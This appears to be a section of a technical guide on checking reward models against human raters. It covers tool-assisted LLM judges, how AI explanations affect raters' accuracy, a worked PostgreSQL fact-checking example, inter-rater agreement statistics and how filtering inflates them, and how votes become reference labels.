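*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of tools more cleanly, but for LLM judges rather than people. Its system first selects the tools that suit an answer. It can split the answer into facts and search the web for each, and it can run code, including to check arithmetic. A language model then reads the results and picks the better answer. If no tool seems useful, an ordinary LLM judge picks instead.

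The researchers built pairs of answers for which they knew the right verdict. For factual questions, they took two answers to the same question and gave one of them one to three errors, such as wrong dates or names. For programming, they paired a correct solution to a competition problem with one that failed its tests.

| Share of pairs judged correctly | Judge without tools | Judge with tools |
|---|---|---|
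| Long factual answers, short instructions | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers, detailed instructions | 78% | 80% |
| Competition programming, detailed instructions | 38% | 72% |

The judges in the table used GPT-4o, an old model now. On the factual pairs, better instructions helped almost as much as the tools did. The tools helped much more on programming. Without them the judge did worse than chance, possibly because it preferred the style of the faulty solutions, which another GPT-4 model had written. Running the code corrected for that.

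Tools did not always help. On one set of difficult mathematics problems, a judge with detailed instructions and no tools beat every version with tools, but tools helped on another set. On easy programming tasks, where judges were already more than 97% accurate, tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 percentage points. Giving GPT-4o a search engine and code execution without the step-by-step procedure brought no notable improvement. A rating team may likewise gain little from instructions that say "you may search" but not what to search for.

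Three people also judged the factual pairs. They declared a tie 18% of the time and were right in 77% of their other verdicts. One to three wrong details in a long answer are evidently easy to miss, and human raters might do better if they checked facts one at a time, as the system did. They might gain less than the judges from running code, since a programmer can spot some bugs by reading. The experiment did not test either possibility.

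### AI help for human raters

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested AI help directly on people. They asked online raters whether single sentences from AI answers were accurate. All raters could search the web, and some also saw output from an AI assistant that searched for evidence, quoted it, reasoned about it and gave a verdict with a confidence level. The team compared nine ways of showing this output against a baseline without the assistant.

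The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least sure. Raters were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% of the time when they saw the assistant's search results and quotations. No other version of the help improved accuracy significantly, including those that added the assistant's reasoning and verdict. The full output helped raters when the assistant was right and misled them when it was wrong, so the effects largely cancelled out. The search results and quotations alone helped when the assistant was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

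In one version, two copies of the assistant argued for opposite verdicts. This didn't mislead people, but it didn't help them either, perhaps because they ignored the arguments.

The benefit of showing evidence also disappeared with practice. In a later round with raters from the same pool, accuracy without help on all sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference on the hard sentences, and the full output made raters less accurate. A tool that helps raters in a pilot may therefore not help them once they have more practice.

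Jain and colleagues got their best result, 91.3%, by accepting the assistant's verdict wherever it was confident and asking people about the rest. This is efficient for checking facts, but it would defeat most of the purpose of a study that tests a reward model against people, because a model would decide about 85% of the labels.

A second experiment shows how AI help can mislead people. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, had 162 members of the public check AI answers about three science news articles. The researchers had made 30% of the answers wrong. One group checked the answers against the full article, another against the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third against an explanation by a language model.

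| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgments that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted as correct | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The first three rows are enough to calculate the last. Accepting a correct answer adds equally to "right" and "accepted", so only the wrong answers create a difference between those two rows. If c is the share of wrong answers that people caught, then

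right − accepted = 0.3 × (2c − 1)

For the group with AI explanations, the difference is −0.057, which gives c ≈ 0.40. This group missed more than half of the errors, but its overall accuracy was not significantly lower than the other groups', so reporting only overall accuracy would have hidden the problem.

The researchers had told the language model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, so a more neutral explanation might do less damage. Still, the results fit with Jain and colleagues' finding, and with the way near experts deferred to a model's reasoning about relevance. *Show me the evidence* (2026), another fact-checking experiment, found that people gave most weight to the underlying evidence, with or without an explanation. For rating technical answers, the best use of AI is probably to find and quote passages, leaving the verdict to the rater.

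Raters could also be given AI critiques, which point out possible flaws in an answer. Jain and colleagues cite work on CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to write such critiques. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

### What goes wrong and how to prevent it

A search can undo the blinding. If one of the answers came from a forum, pasting the question into a search engine may bring up the original thread, which shows the rater where the answer came from, whether it was accepted and how many votes it got. Before the study, someone who won't rate answers should search for each question and remove or flag any pair whose source turns up. Raters should search for single claims, not the whole question. The software can log their searches and the pages they open, so the team can see who found a source anyway and analyse those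 ratings separately.

Even when AI is banned, raters may accidentally read AI-written summaries, which search engines often place above the links. The most reliable remedy is a search page that leaves out the summaries. Raters can also attach the page and passage that settled each claim, which makes it harder to rely on a summary. The team should still expect some AI-written text in the pages themselves.

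Raters may check whatever is easiest to check. In an answer about a bridge, they might confirm the year it opened and skip the load calculation. Requiring a minimum number of checks won't prevent this if raters choose the claims, because they could just check three dates. An expert who hasn't seen the reward models' scores could mark the two or three claims that each answer's conclusion depends on. Raters would have to check those claims and could check others. Both answers should have the same number of marked claims, because raters will usually find more errors in an answer they check more.

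Choosing a time limit is also difficult. People without a time limit wrote the answer key for the web research tasks in *VeriWeb* (2025), but accuracy dropped substantially when people had only 12 minutes per task. *K-BrowseComp* (2026) gave four native Korean speakers 30 minutes per question and let them use any search engine but no AI assistants. They still did poorly on the questions from its verified set. But without a limit, some raters would spend an hour on a claim that hardly matters. If the team in the example allowed 15 minutes per verdict and raters used all of it, the 900 verdicts would take 225 hours, and the cost would triple to $6,975 at $31 an hour. Raters who run out of time should mark the answer "cannot tell" rather than guess whether it contains a major error.

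The hardest failure to detect is when raters pick up an error from an AI system and the reward model makes the same error, because their agreement raises the reward model's measured accuracy. Raters can reduce this risk by voting before they see any AI output and recording any change afterwards. Jain and colleagues point to earlier research in which deciding before seeing AI advice made people less likely to over-rely on it.

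To measure the effect of tools, the team can have one randomly chosen rater out of the three on each pair work without them. That gives 300 verdicts without tools and 600 with them, on the same pairs. If X agrees with 66% of the first group and 74% of the second, the tools have brought the raters closer to X. This could be good or bad, since the tools may have helped raters find real errors that X also penalises. Pairs with planted errors can help the team tell which. If raters with tools also catch more of the planted errors, the tools are probably improving the labels. Otherwise, the extra agreement is suspect.

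### One pair checked from start to finish

Suppose a user asks about PostgreSQL, a database program: "We run version 16 and have a table with 200 million rows. Can we add a `created_at` column with `now()` as its default, without PostgreSQL rewriting the whole table?" A default is the value the database fills in when nobody supplies one, and `now()` returns the time. A rewrite copies every row to a new file and blocks all other use of the table until it finishes.

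Answer A is short. It says yes, because PostgreSQL 11 and later can store such a default once instead of writing it into every row. All existing rows will show the same time. The command still locks the table briefly, so the user should limit how long it waits for the lock.

Answer B is longer and better organised. It says no, because version 11 made this fast only for constants, whereas `now()` gives a different value for each row. It recommends adding an empty column, setting the default for new rows, and then filling in the old rows in batches.

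Both answers sound like they were written by someone who knows databases. The rater is a programmer who uses PostgreSQL but has never made this change to a large table. The rater lists the claims that matter and checks them.

| Claim | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The faster method exists in version 16 (both answers) | Release notes | True, since version 11 |
| `now()` gives each row a different value (B) | Manual page on time functions | False, it returns the time the transaction began |
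| Using `now()` forces a rewrite (B) | Manual page on the command, then a test run | False |
| Existing rows all show the same time (A) | Test run | True |
| The lock is brief (A) | Manual page on locks | Depends partly on what else is using the table |

The third claim takes the most work to check. The release notes for version 11 mention only constant defaults, which seems to support B. According to the manual, however, the rule covers any default that isn't "volatile", which includes any whose value can't change from row to row while the command runs. The rater thinks `now()` qualifies but isn't certain, so a test is worth the time.

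The rater installs PostgreSQL 16, creates a table with a million rows, and notes the number of the file that stores it. A rewrite would put the table in a new file with a new number. After the rater adds the `created_at` column with `now()`, the number is the same. The rater also counts the distinct times in the column and finds only one. The rater then repeats the test with `clock_timestamp()`, which gives each row a different value, and the file number changes. This confirms that the test can detect a rewrite.

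The test can't show how long the command would wait for its lock on the user's busy system, or whether B's slower procedure would be worth the trouble. That procedure works, and it would be the better choice if the user wanted to fill in old rows' real creation dates from another source. But the user didn't ask for that, and B's reason for avoiding the simple command is false.

Under the instruction sheet, B has a major error because it leaves the reader with a wrong explanation, and A has none. The rater marks A "much better" and writes, "B says that `now()` forces a rewrite, but the manual and a test on version 16 show that it doesn't." The check might take 15 minutes. A rater who stopped at the release notes after two minutes would probably have chosen B and could have cited an official page in support.

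## Measuring how far raters agree

Suppose a second rater judges the PostgreSQL pair, reads only the release notes and votes for B. One of the two votes is wrong, but the team can't tell which from the votes alone. It can use the rate of disagreement across 900 votes to estimate how far to trust a single verdict. If raters disagree much more in one subject, or on one question on the form, the team should look there for unclear instructions or unqualified raters.

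Raters can agree and still be wrong, though, for example if they all stop at the release notes. Raters who always picked the longer answer would get a perfect score on every measure below. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, James (2026) warns that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement, and that tight deadlines may raise it by pushing people towards superficial judgments.

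### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Two raters compare the same 100 pairs, with these results:

| | Rater 2 prefers A | Rater 2 prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 prefers A | 40 | 10 |
| Rater 1 prefers B | 15 | 35 |

They gave the same verdict on 40 + 35 = 75 pairs, so raw agreement is 75%. Two people tossing coins would have agreed on about half. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this by measuring how much of the distance from chance to perfect agreement the raters covered:

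kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement depends on how often each rater chose each answer. Rater 1 chose A on 50% of pairs and rater 2 on 55%. If their choices were independent, both would choose A on 0.50 × 0.55 = 27.5% of pairs and both would choose B on 0.50 × 0.45 = 22.5%, so they would agree on 50% of pairs. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.50. A negative kappa would mean that they agreed less often than expected by chance.

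With only 100 pairs, that 0.50 is imprecise. If the expected agreement is treated as fixed, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25/100)/(1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.17

so the true kappa could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.67.

Cohen's kappa is suitable when the same two raters judged every pair, because it calculates the agreement expected by chance from how often each rater chose each option. The expected agreement would therefore change if one rater chose A far more often than the other.

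### Two balanced options

When both answers win about equally often, expected agreement is 50% and the formula shrinks to

kappa = 2 × agreement − 1

In a blinded study with two options, A and B usually each get about half the votes, because the software assigns the letters to the answers at random. Chance agreement is then about 50%, so kappa adds no information to raw agreement, though it has the advantage that guessing scores 0. The team has to record each vote under the answer's code rather than its side of the screen. Otherwise, two raters who saw the answers in opposite orders would appear to disagree whenever they agreed.

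Adding a tie option lowers the agreement expected by chance, so raw percentages from forms with different numbers of options are not comparable. Dsouza and Kovatchev's raters, who could also choose "neither", agreed on 59% of items when they compared replies directly, which gave a kappa of 0.40. With two balanced options, the same 59% would have given 0.18. The way a study counts ties also matters. In the ScholarQA-CS2 study, reported agreement rose from 55.0% to 82.9% when a tie counted as half.

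### Three or more raters

The team has three votes on every pair of answers, but not always from the same three people. Fleiss' kappa suits this data because it doesn't depend on who cast each vote. For each pair of answers, it takes the share of rater pairings that agree. This share is 1 if all three raters chose the same option and 1/3 if they split two to one, since only one of the three pairings then agrees. The observed agreement is the average of these shares. To get the expected agreement, the formula squares each option's share of all the votes and adds the squares.

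Suppose the raters are unanimous on 180 of the 300 pairs and split on 120. Observed agreement is (180 × 1 + 120 × 1/3)/300 = 73.3%. If each letter received half the votes, expected agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and kappa is 0.47. Three raters choosing at random would be unanimous on a quarter of pairs, so 60% unanimity is better than it may look.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.428 for expert comparisons of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Three experts from a pool of 16, all with at least a master's degree, compared each pair. Raw agreement was 71.4%, so the shortcut for balanced options gives the same kappa, 2 × 0.714 − 1 = 0.428. The 95% interval runs from 0.412 to 0.444, far narrower than the one for 100 pairs. All three experts chose the same report in 57.8% of the pairs.

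Agreement varied by topic, and the shortcut also works backwards to show by how much. These percentages assume that the options were balanced within each topic:

| Topic | Fleiss' kappa | Agreement it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Law and regulation | 0.503 | 75% |
| Science and technology | 0.476 | 74% |
| Daily life | 0.371 | 69% |
| Arts | 0.348 | 67% |

The researchers' contrast between more verifiable topics and inherently subjective ones is plausible, but the gap between law and the arts is only about eight agreements per hundred. Experts also disagreed on more than a few of the science pairs. The pairs were hard by design, since the team had removed reports with evident factual errors and kept the two best for each question. Experts would probably agree more often on everyday science answers, some of which contain plain mistakes.

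### Missing votes

Raters who decline questions outside their field leave gaps, and Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of votes on every pair. Krippendorff's alpha doesn't. It counts disagreements instead of agreements:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement/expected disagreement

Take ten pairs for which the team wanted three votes each:

| Votes received | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Three, unanimous | 4 |
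| Three, split two to one | 2 |
| Two, the same | 2 |
| Two, different | 1 |
| One | 1 |

The pair with one vote drops out because that vote can't be compared with another. That leaves 24 votes, 12 for A and 12 for B. For each vote, we calculate the share of the other votes on the same pair that differ from it, and the average of these shares is the observed disagreement. In a two-to-one split, the lone vote differs from both others and each of those differs from one of the other two, so the shares add up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. The two pairs split this way contribute 4 and the pair with two different votes contributes 2, so the observed disagreement is 6/24 = 0.25. Two votes drawn at random from all 24 would differ with probability 12/23, or 0.52. Alpha is 1 − 0.25/0.52 = 0.52.

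Fleiss' kappa could have used only the six complete pairs and would have been 0.56. Menzner and Leidner (2026) show in *Multi-Label Agreement* that when no votes are missing, the two measures differ only by a small-sample correction, which shrinks as the number of votes grows.

Alpha can't correct for votes that are missing systematically. If raters skip the pairs they find hardest, the remaining votes come from easier pairs and alpha is too high. The team should therefore report how many votes are missing and in which subjects.

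### Strength of preference

Suppose raters use a six-step scale, scored from −3 ("A is much better") through −1 ("A is slightly better") and 1 ("B is slightly better") to 3 ("B is much better"). Ordinary kappa treats every mismatch alike, so 2 against 3 counts as badly as −3 against 3. Weighted kappa gives credit for near misses. The usual version squares the gap between the two scores:

weighted kappa = 1 − average squared gap on the same pair/average squared gap expected by chance

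For example, rater 1 scores four pairs 3, 1, −1 and −3, and rater 2 scores them 2, 2, −2 and −2. Their scores for each pair differ by one step, so the average squared gap is 1. Comparing each of rater 1's scores with all four of rater 2's gives an average squared gap of 9, so weighted kappa is 1 − 1/9 = 0.89. Ordinary kappa is 0 because the raters never gave a pair the same score, even though they picked the same winner every time.

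Squared gaps don't separate disagreement about which answer is better from disagreement about how much better it is. Two raters who choose −1 and 1 disagree about the winner, and two who choose 1 and 3 agree about it, but the squared gap is 4 in both cases. Software that numbers the steps from one to six makes this worse, because −1 and 1 become neighbours and their squared gap falls to 1. A reward model's pairwise accuracy depends only on the winner, so a team that uses a strength scale should also calculate ordinary kappa on the direction of each vote.

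Weighted kappa is a measure for two raters. With more raters or missing votes, alpha with squared gaps does the same job.

### When nearly all the labels are the same

The instruction sheet also asks whether each answer contains a major error. If the systems are good, most answers won't, and this affects kappa a great deal. Suppose two raters check 100 answers:

| | Rater 2: no major error | Rater 2: major error |
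|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: no major error | 85 | 5 |
| Rater 1: major error | 5 | 5 |

The two raters agree on 90 of the 100 answers. But each chooses "no major error" 90% of the time, so they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of answers by chance. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44, lower than in the first example, where the raters agreed on only 75% of answers.

Kappa can fall to zero even when raters agree on most items, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), two people checked a model's output, most of which was correct. On some sets they agreed on most items, but kappa was 0.000 because one of them had marked every item the same way. When one rater gives every item the same label, observed agreement equals the agreement expected by chance, however the other rater labels the items.

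Gwet's AC1 is an alternative that its inventor designed to avoid the paradox. It has the same form as kappa with a different expected agreement, which for two labels is

expected agreement = 2 × p × (1 − p)

where p is the overall share of one label. Here that is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18) = 0.88.

The same 100 answers therefore yield 0.44 or 0.88. AC1, which gives the higher figure, has a serious flaw of its own, because Menzner and Leidner point out that it can be positive even when raters choose independently of each other. Two raters who ignored the answers and each marked 90% of them "no major error" at random would agree 82% of the time. Their kappa would be 0, and their AC1 would be (0.82 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18) = 0.78.

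Rater 1 found ten major errors, the rare label, and rater 2 confirmed only five of them. That is a poor result for a study that depends on raters catching false statements, and kappa reflects it better than AC1 does. If the aim were only to certify that a batch of answers was mostly sound, the 90% agreement would be more relevant. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main measure in advance, so that nobody picks the most flattering one later, and reporting raw agreement and the share of each label alongside it.

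Preferences can also be lopsided if the team records them by system. Suppose the table above showed preferences between systems M and N, with both raters preferring M's answer on 85 pairs. Kappa would again be 0.44. If the team instead randomly coded the two answers in each pair as 1 and 2, each code would win about half the time and kappa would be 2 × 0.90 − 1 = 0.80, although no vote had changed. The 0.80 includes the raters' shared preference for M as agreement, while the 0.44 reflects how well they agree on which pairs are exceptions to it. Random codes are suitable for testing whether a reward model orders individual answers correctly, but the lower kappa is a warning that raters may simply be recognising M.

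### Lopsided labels in a legal study

In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) used four LLM judges instead of human raters to label 1,139 answers to questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. One label was for faithfulness, meaning whether the passages supplied with the question supported the answer. The options were "fully supported", "partially supported", "unsupported" and "contradicted", and 86% of the labels were "fully supported".

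| | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 84.3% | 74.7% | 0.379 |
| Completeness | 91.5% | 69.4% | 0.722 |
| Correctness | 94.2% | 74.7% | 0.771 |

The low kappa for faithfulness is only partly due to the dominance of one label, the explanation the researchers give. When one label dominates, each disagreement lowers kappa more, but correctness had the same expected agreement and twice the kappa. The judges also disagreed about faithfulness nearly three times as often as about correctness, in 15.7% of comparisons against 5.8%.

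AC1 would hide most of this difference. For more than two labels, *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives AC1's expected agreement as the sum of p × (1 − p) over all the labels, divided by the number of labels minus one. For faithfulness, this is 0.253/3 = 0.084, so AC1 is about 0.83. For correctness, AC1 is 0.92.

Franzone and colleagues also checked whether the disagreements affected the preference pairs they built from the labels. When they rebuilt the pairs from the other judges' labels, 91.7% kept the same winner and only 1.2% reversed. A team with human raters could run the same check by forming its reference labels from different subsets of the votes. Neither check can detect errors that all the judges or raters share.

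### Which measure to use

| Votes | Measure |
|---|---|
| Two raters who both judged every pair | Cohen's kappa |
| Several raters, with the same number of votes on every pair | Fleiss' kappa |
| Some votes missing | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Steps of strength | Weighted kappa for two raters, alpha with squared gaps for more |
| One label far more common than the others | Kappa, agreement on the rare label, and AC1 as a cross-check |

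The team in the example would use Fleiss' kappa for preferences if every pair has three votes, and alpha if raters have declined some.

All these measures describe single raters, whereas the team will compare the reward models with labels that combine three votes. Combined labels are steadier. In *k-Rater Reliability* (2022), one set of single ratings of word similarity agreed with a repeat of the study at an alpha of 0.574, while averages of 13 ratings reached 0.940. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of k ratings, when one rating has reliability r, is

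reliability = k × r/(1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.574, this predicts a reliability of 0.95 for 13 ratings and 0.80 for three. A direct check is to have a second panel judge some of the same items. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) had people with degrees in the subject grade documents blind. The first panel's average grades had a rank correlation of 0.773 with those of a second, independent panel.

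### How filtering raises agreement

HelpSteer3-Preference may have the highest rater agreement of any large public set of human preferences on technical questions. Wang and colleagues had three to five people judge each comparison on the six-step scale, and more than 6,400 people took part. Raters in the science pool had degrees in relevant subjects, and those in the code pool had worked in software engineering.

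| Pool | Comparisons | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 0.896 |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 4,918 | 0.894 |
| Code | 8,857 | 0.897 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 0.857 |
| All | 40,476 | 0.890 |

These figures are much higher than the 0.428 for the experts who compared research reports, but the team calculated them after removing much of the disagreement. It dropped every comparison that any rater had marked "neither response is valid". For each remaining comparison, it kept only the three scores closest to one another, and it dropped the comparison if those three spanned more than two points. The researchers attribute the high agreement to strict recruitment, quality control and this filtering.

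The predecessor, HelpSteer2-Preference, shows how much filtering can raise agreement. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.489 for the raw scores. It rose to 0.843 after they kept the closest three scores for each comparison and dropped comparisons where those three were far apart, and to 0.878 after they also dropped comparisons whose average rounded to zero. In one of their examples, the scores are −3, −1, 2 and 3. The closest three are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so they dropped the comparison.

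Filtering out items on which raters differ widely inflates agreement. Suppose three raters ignore the answers and each roll a die whose faces stand for −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. Of the 216 equally likely results, the filter keeps the 60 in which the scores span two points or less. All three scores favour A in 27 of these and B in another 27, and the other six mix −1 and 1. Weighted kappa is high for the results that remain because the scores are close within each result but range across the whole scale from one result to another.

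| | Dice: results left | Dice: weighted kappa | HelpSteer2-Preference: weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 216 | 0 | 0.489 |
| Wide spreads removed | 60 | 0.83 | 0.843 |
| Averages of zero also removed | 54 | 0.86 | 0.878 |

Dice rolls score almost as high as the human raters. If the software numbers the steps from one to six, the dice rolls score 0.76 and 0.77, which is still high. A weighted kappa near 0.9 after this filtering is therefore very weak evidence that raters agree. The raw kappa and the share of comparisons that the filter removes are much better evidence. The filter removes 75% of the dice results, while Wang and colleagues removed about 30% of their comparisons. Their raters were clearly not guessing, but they agreed only moderately.

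Filtering may still be right for training data, because a reward model learns little from labels that are close to random. When the data is for evaluating a reward model, filtering can also remove a correct judgment. Suppose four people judge the PostgreSQL pair. Three stop at the release notes and score it 2, 2 and 3 in favour of B, and the fourth runs the test and scores it −3. The filter discards the fourth score as an outlier, which leaves strong agreement on the wrong answer.

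Kappa can also mislead when raters choose extreme scores less often. This lowers the disagreement expected by chance, which lowers kappa even if the raters' scores are just as close. The multilingual pool's lower figure may therefore not reflect less consistent raters. A rough calculation from the published spreads puts the typical gap between two raters' scores at about one point in both the multilingual and the science pools.

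### Whether raters agree with themselves

Two raters may disagree because they hold different standards, or because their own answers vary from day to day. Asking each rater the same question twice distinguishes these causes. Within-rater agreement also limits agreement between raters. If raters repeat their own verdict only 75% of the time, two such raters can't be expected to agree with each other more often than that.

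In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. Each comparison was between two answers to the person's own question, one written with access to facts about that person and one without. They favoured the same answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%), including 34 of the 46 they had first judged "much better" and 17 of the 29 they had first judged "slightly better".

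Strong preferences are plausibly steadier than slight ones, but the sample is too small to establish this. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 22. Raters could also choose "about the same", and switching to it counted as a change, which is easier to make from "slightly better" than from "much better". The researchers responded by testing their reward model only on the strong preferences, which gives a more stable target but removes the pairs that people find hardest to decide.

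People judging whether an answer suits them personally may be less consistent than an engineer checking a claim about lithium plating. The team can measure each rater's consistency by mixing 20 or 30 earlier pairs into their later work, after a week or two and with the sides swapped. If raters match their own earlier verdicts 95% of the time and one another's 72% of the time, they hold different standards, and better instructions might help. If both figures are near 72%, the answers in each pair are close in quality or the raters are careless, and extra votes would help more. Raters who remember a pair will tend to repeat their old verdict, so their true consistency may be somewhat lower than measured.

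### Verbal grades

Many papers translate kappa into words with a scale that J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977:

| Kappa | Grade |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions between their grades were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. The examples in this section show that the grades mean little without details. Agreement on 90 items in 100 counts as "moderate" if the team records preferences by system and "substantial" if it uses random codes. Agreement between the dice counts as "almost perfect" after filtering. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* notes that the grades don't apply to AC1, because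 its values aren't comparable with kappa's.

Many journals and researchers expect a kappa of at least 0.6. *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) argues that this is unreasonable for subjective tasks with raters of varied backgrounds, and notes that preference evaluations typically fall between 0.3 and 0.5. A kappa of 0.428 for experts comparing two good reports is within that range. Even if a low kappa is typical for the field, it still means that single votes are unreliable.

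Wong and colleagues propose comparing agreement within a group of raters to agreement between that group and another that judges the same items. This would suit the team's comparison of deep and near experts. Suppose kappa is 0.50 among the deep experts and 0.40 among the near experts, and 0.36 when each deep expert is matched with each near expert. The last figure looks low, but neither group agrees well even internally. Dividing by the geometric mean of the two internal figures corrects for that:

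0.36/√(0.50 × 0.40) = 0.80

The result approximates what the correlation between the two groups' average verdicts would be without individual noise. A value of 0.80 would suggest that the groups mostly want the same things from an answer. If the figure between groups were 0.18, the result would be 0.40, and the choice of raters would largely determine which reward model won. With only 60 shared pairs, either result would be a rough estimate.

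### What to report

A reader needs the following to judge how far the raters agreed:

- the number of pairs, raters and votes per pair, with the number of missing votes and the reasons for them
- raw agreement, and the full table of counts or the share of votes for each option
- the exact name of the main measure, including any weights, and whether the team chose it before seeing the votes
- a 95% interval, calculated by resampling whole questions if some pairs share one
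- how the team coded the answers and counted ties
- agreement before any filtering, followed by each filtering step, the share of pairs it removed and the agreement afterwards
- separate figures for each subject, for deep and near experts, and for the question about major errors, including how often a second rater confirmed an error
- how often raters repeated their own verdicts, and after how long
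- the individual votes, with raters' names replaced by codes, so that others can calculate a different measure

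## Comparing reward-model scores with human rankings

The team has 900 votes on its 300 pairs and the scores that X and Y gave all 600 answers. It has to turn each pair's votes into one reference label, turn each pair of scores into a choice, and count how often the choice matches the label. How it does this can change the result by ten percentage points or more. The team also needs to know how well a perfect reward model would do, because no model can fully agree with raters who disagree among themselves.

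### Turning votes into a reference label

The simplest label is the answer that most raters preferred. Because the instruction sheet also lets raters choose "neither is usable", a pair can end up with one vote for A, one for B and one for neither. The team should set such pairs aside and report how many there were.

If raters also scored the strength of their preference, the team can average those scores instead of taking the majority vote. Suppose three raters give a pair −3, 1 and 1 on the scale from −3 to 3, where negative scores favour A. The majority favours B, but the average is −0.33, which favours A. For the PostgreSQL pair, the average would be right if the −3 came from the one rater who ran the test. But averaging gives extra weight to anyone who habitually picks extreme scores. The majority vote is the safer main label, and the team can report how many labels the average would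 reverse.

### Ranking several answers to one question

When raters compare several answers to one question two at a time, the team can fit the Bradley–Terry formula to their votes and rank the answers by the fitted scores. Suppose three raters compare answers P, Q and R. P beats Q by two votes to one, Q beats R by two to one, and P beats R by three to none. The best-fitting scores are about 1.15 for P, 0 for Q and −1.15 for R. With these scores, P would be expected to beat Q 76% of the time, more than the 67% in the direct vote, because the fit also includes P's clear win over R.

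Votes can also conflict so that no ranking satisfies them all, as when raters prefer P to Q, Q to R and R to P. *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to resolve such cycles for CheemsBench, a test of reward models on Chinese prompts. Each prompt has five answers from different language models. Different raters rank five overlapping sets of three neighbouring answers. If the answers sit in a circle, as the published example suggests, raters judge five of the ten possible pairs twice and the other five only once.

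The researchers then build a ranking in four steps:

1. They draw each answer as a point and each preference as an arrow from the better answer to the worse.
2. They search for cycles, where following the arrows leads back to the start.
3. They merge the answers in a cycle into one point, which makes them tied, and repeat the search until no cycles remain.
4. They sort the remaining points so that every arrow leads down the ranking.

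In the paper's example, answer 1 ranks first, answers 2 and 3 tie for second, and answers 4 and 5 tie for last. The two ties leave eight of the ten pairs usable.

This method ties answers when raters' votes contradict one another, but a single odd vote can erase a lot of information. If the other votes rank five answers from 1 (best) to 5 and one rater puts answer 5 above answer 1, all five lie on a cycle and therefore tie. In a Bradley–Terry fit, the other votes would outweigh the odd one. The 1,146 CheemsBench prompts from public datasets could have produced 11,460 pairs but produced 7,838, so ties and discarded answers removed 32%.

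### What is lost when disputed pairs are dropped

Some teams keep only the pairs on which raters agreed. Suppose that X and Y had these results on the 180 unanimous pairs and 120 split pairs from the previous section:

| Pairs ordered correctly | All 300 | 180 unanimous | 120 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 216 (72%) | 148 (82%) | 68 (57%) |
| Y | 201 (67%) | 134 (74%) | 67 (56%) |

Dropping the split pairs would raise X's accuracy from 72% to 82% without any change in X. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) describes the same effect with an LLM judge. Five people labelled each item, and all five agreed on about a quarter of them. On those items, the judge matched their label 93% of the time when it gave a two-way verdict. Its performance declined as the raters agreed less.

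The team should report results for all pairs and for unanimous pairs side by side. Disputed pairs could be dropped because their labels are the least reliable and the difference between the answers may hardly matter to users. But dropping them, like the filtering described earlier, makes the test easier than real use and can hide cases where the minority vote was correct.

The models can also be scored against every individual vote, so that a split pair counts for less than a unanimous one. X then matches 632 of the 900 votes (70%) and Y matches 589 (65%).

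### Turning scores into choices

The answer with the higher score counts as the reward model's choice. Ties almost never occur, because two answers almost never get exactly the same score. If raters could declare ties, the team can set a threshold and treat any smaller gap between scores as a tie. With a threshold of 0.2, scores of 1.4 and 1.3 would count as a tie.

*Ties Matter* (2023), which examines automatic metrics for machine translation, treats each comparison as a decision among three options and counts a matching tie as correct. It proposes choosing the threshold, the score difference below which two outputs count as tied, that gives the highest accuracy. Choosing it on the test pairs would overstate the model's accuracy, so the team should set aside other pairs for this. X and Y need separate thresholds because their scores are on different scales.

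A single accuracy figure can hide how a reward model handles ties. Suppose raters tied 60 of 300 pairs, and the model predicted 50 ties, 20 of which matched the raters' ties. If it also picked the same winner as the raters in 160 other pairs, its overall accuracy is 180 out of 300, or 60%. But only 40% of its predicted ties were correct, and it identified only a third of the raters' ties. When it picked a winner, it was right on 160 of 250 pairs, or 64%.

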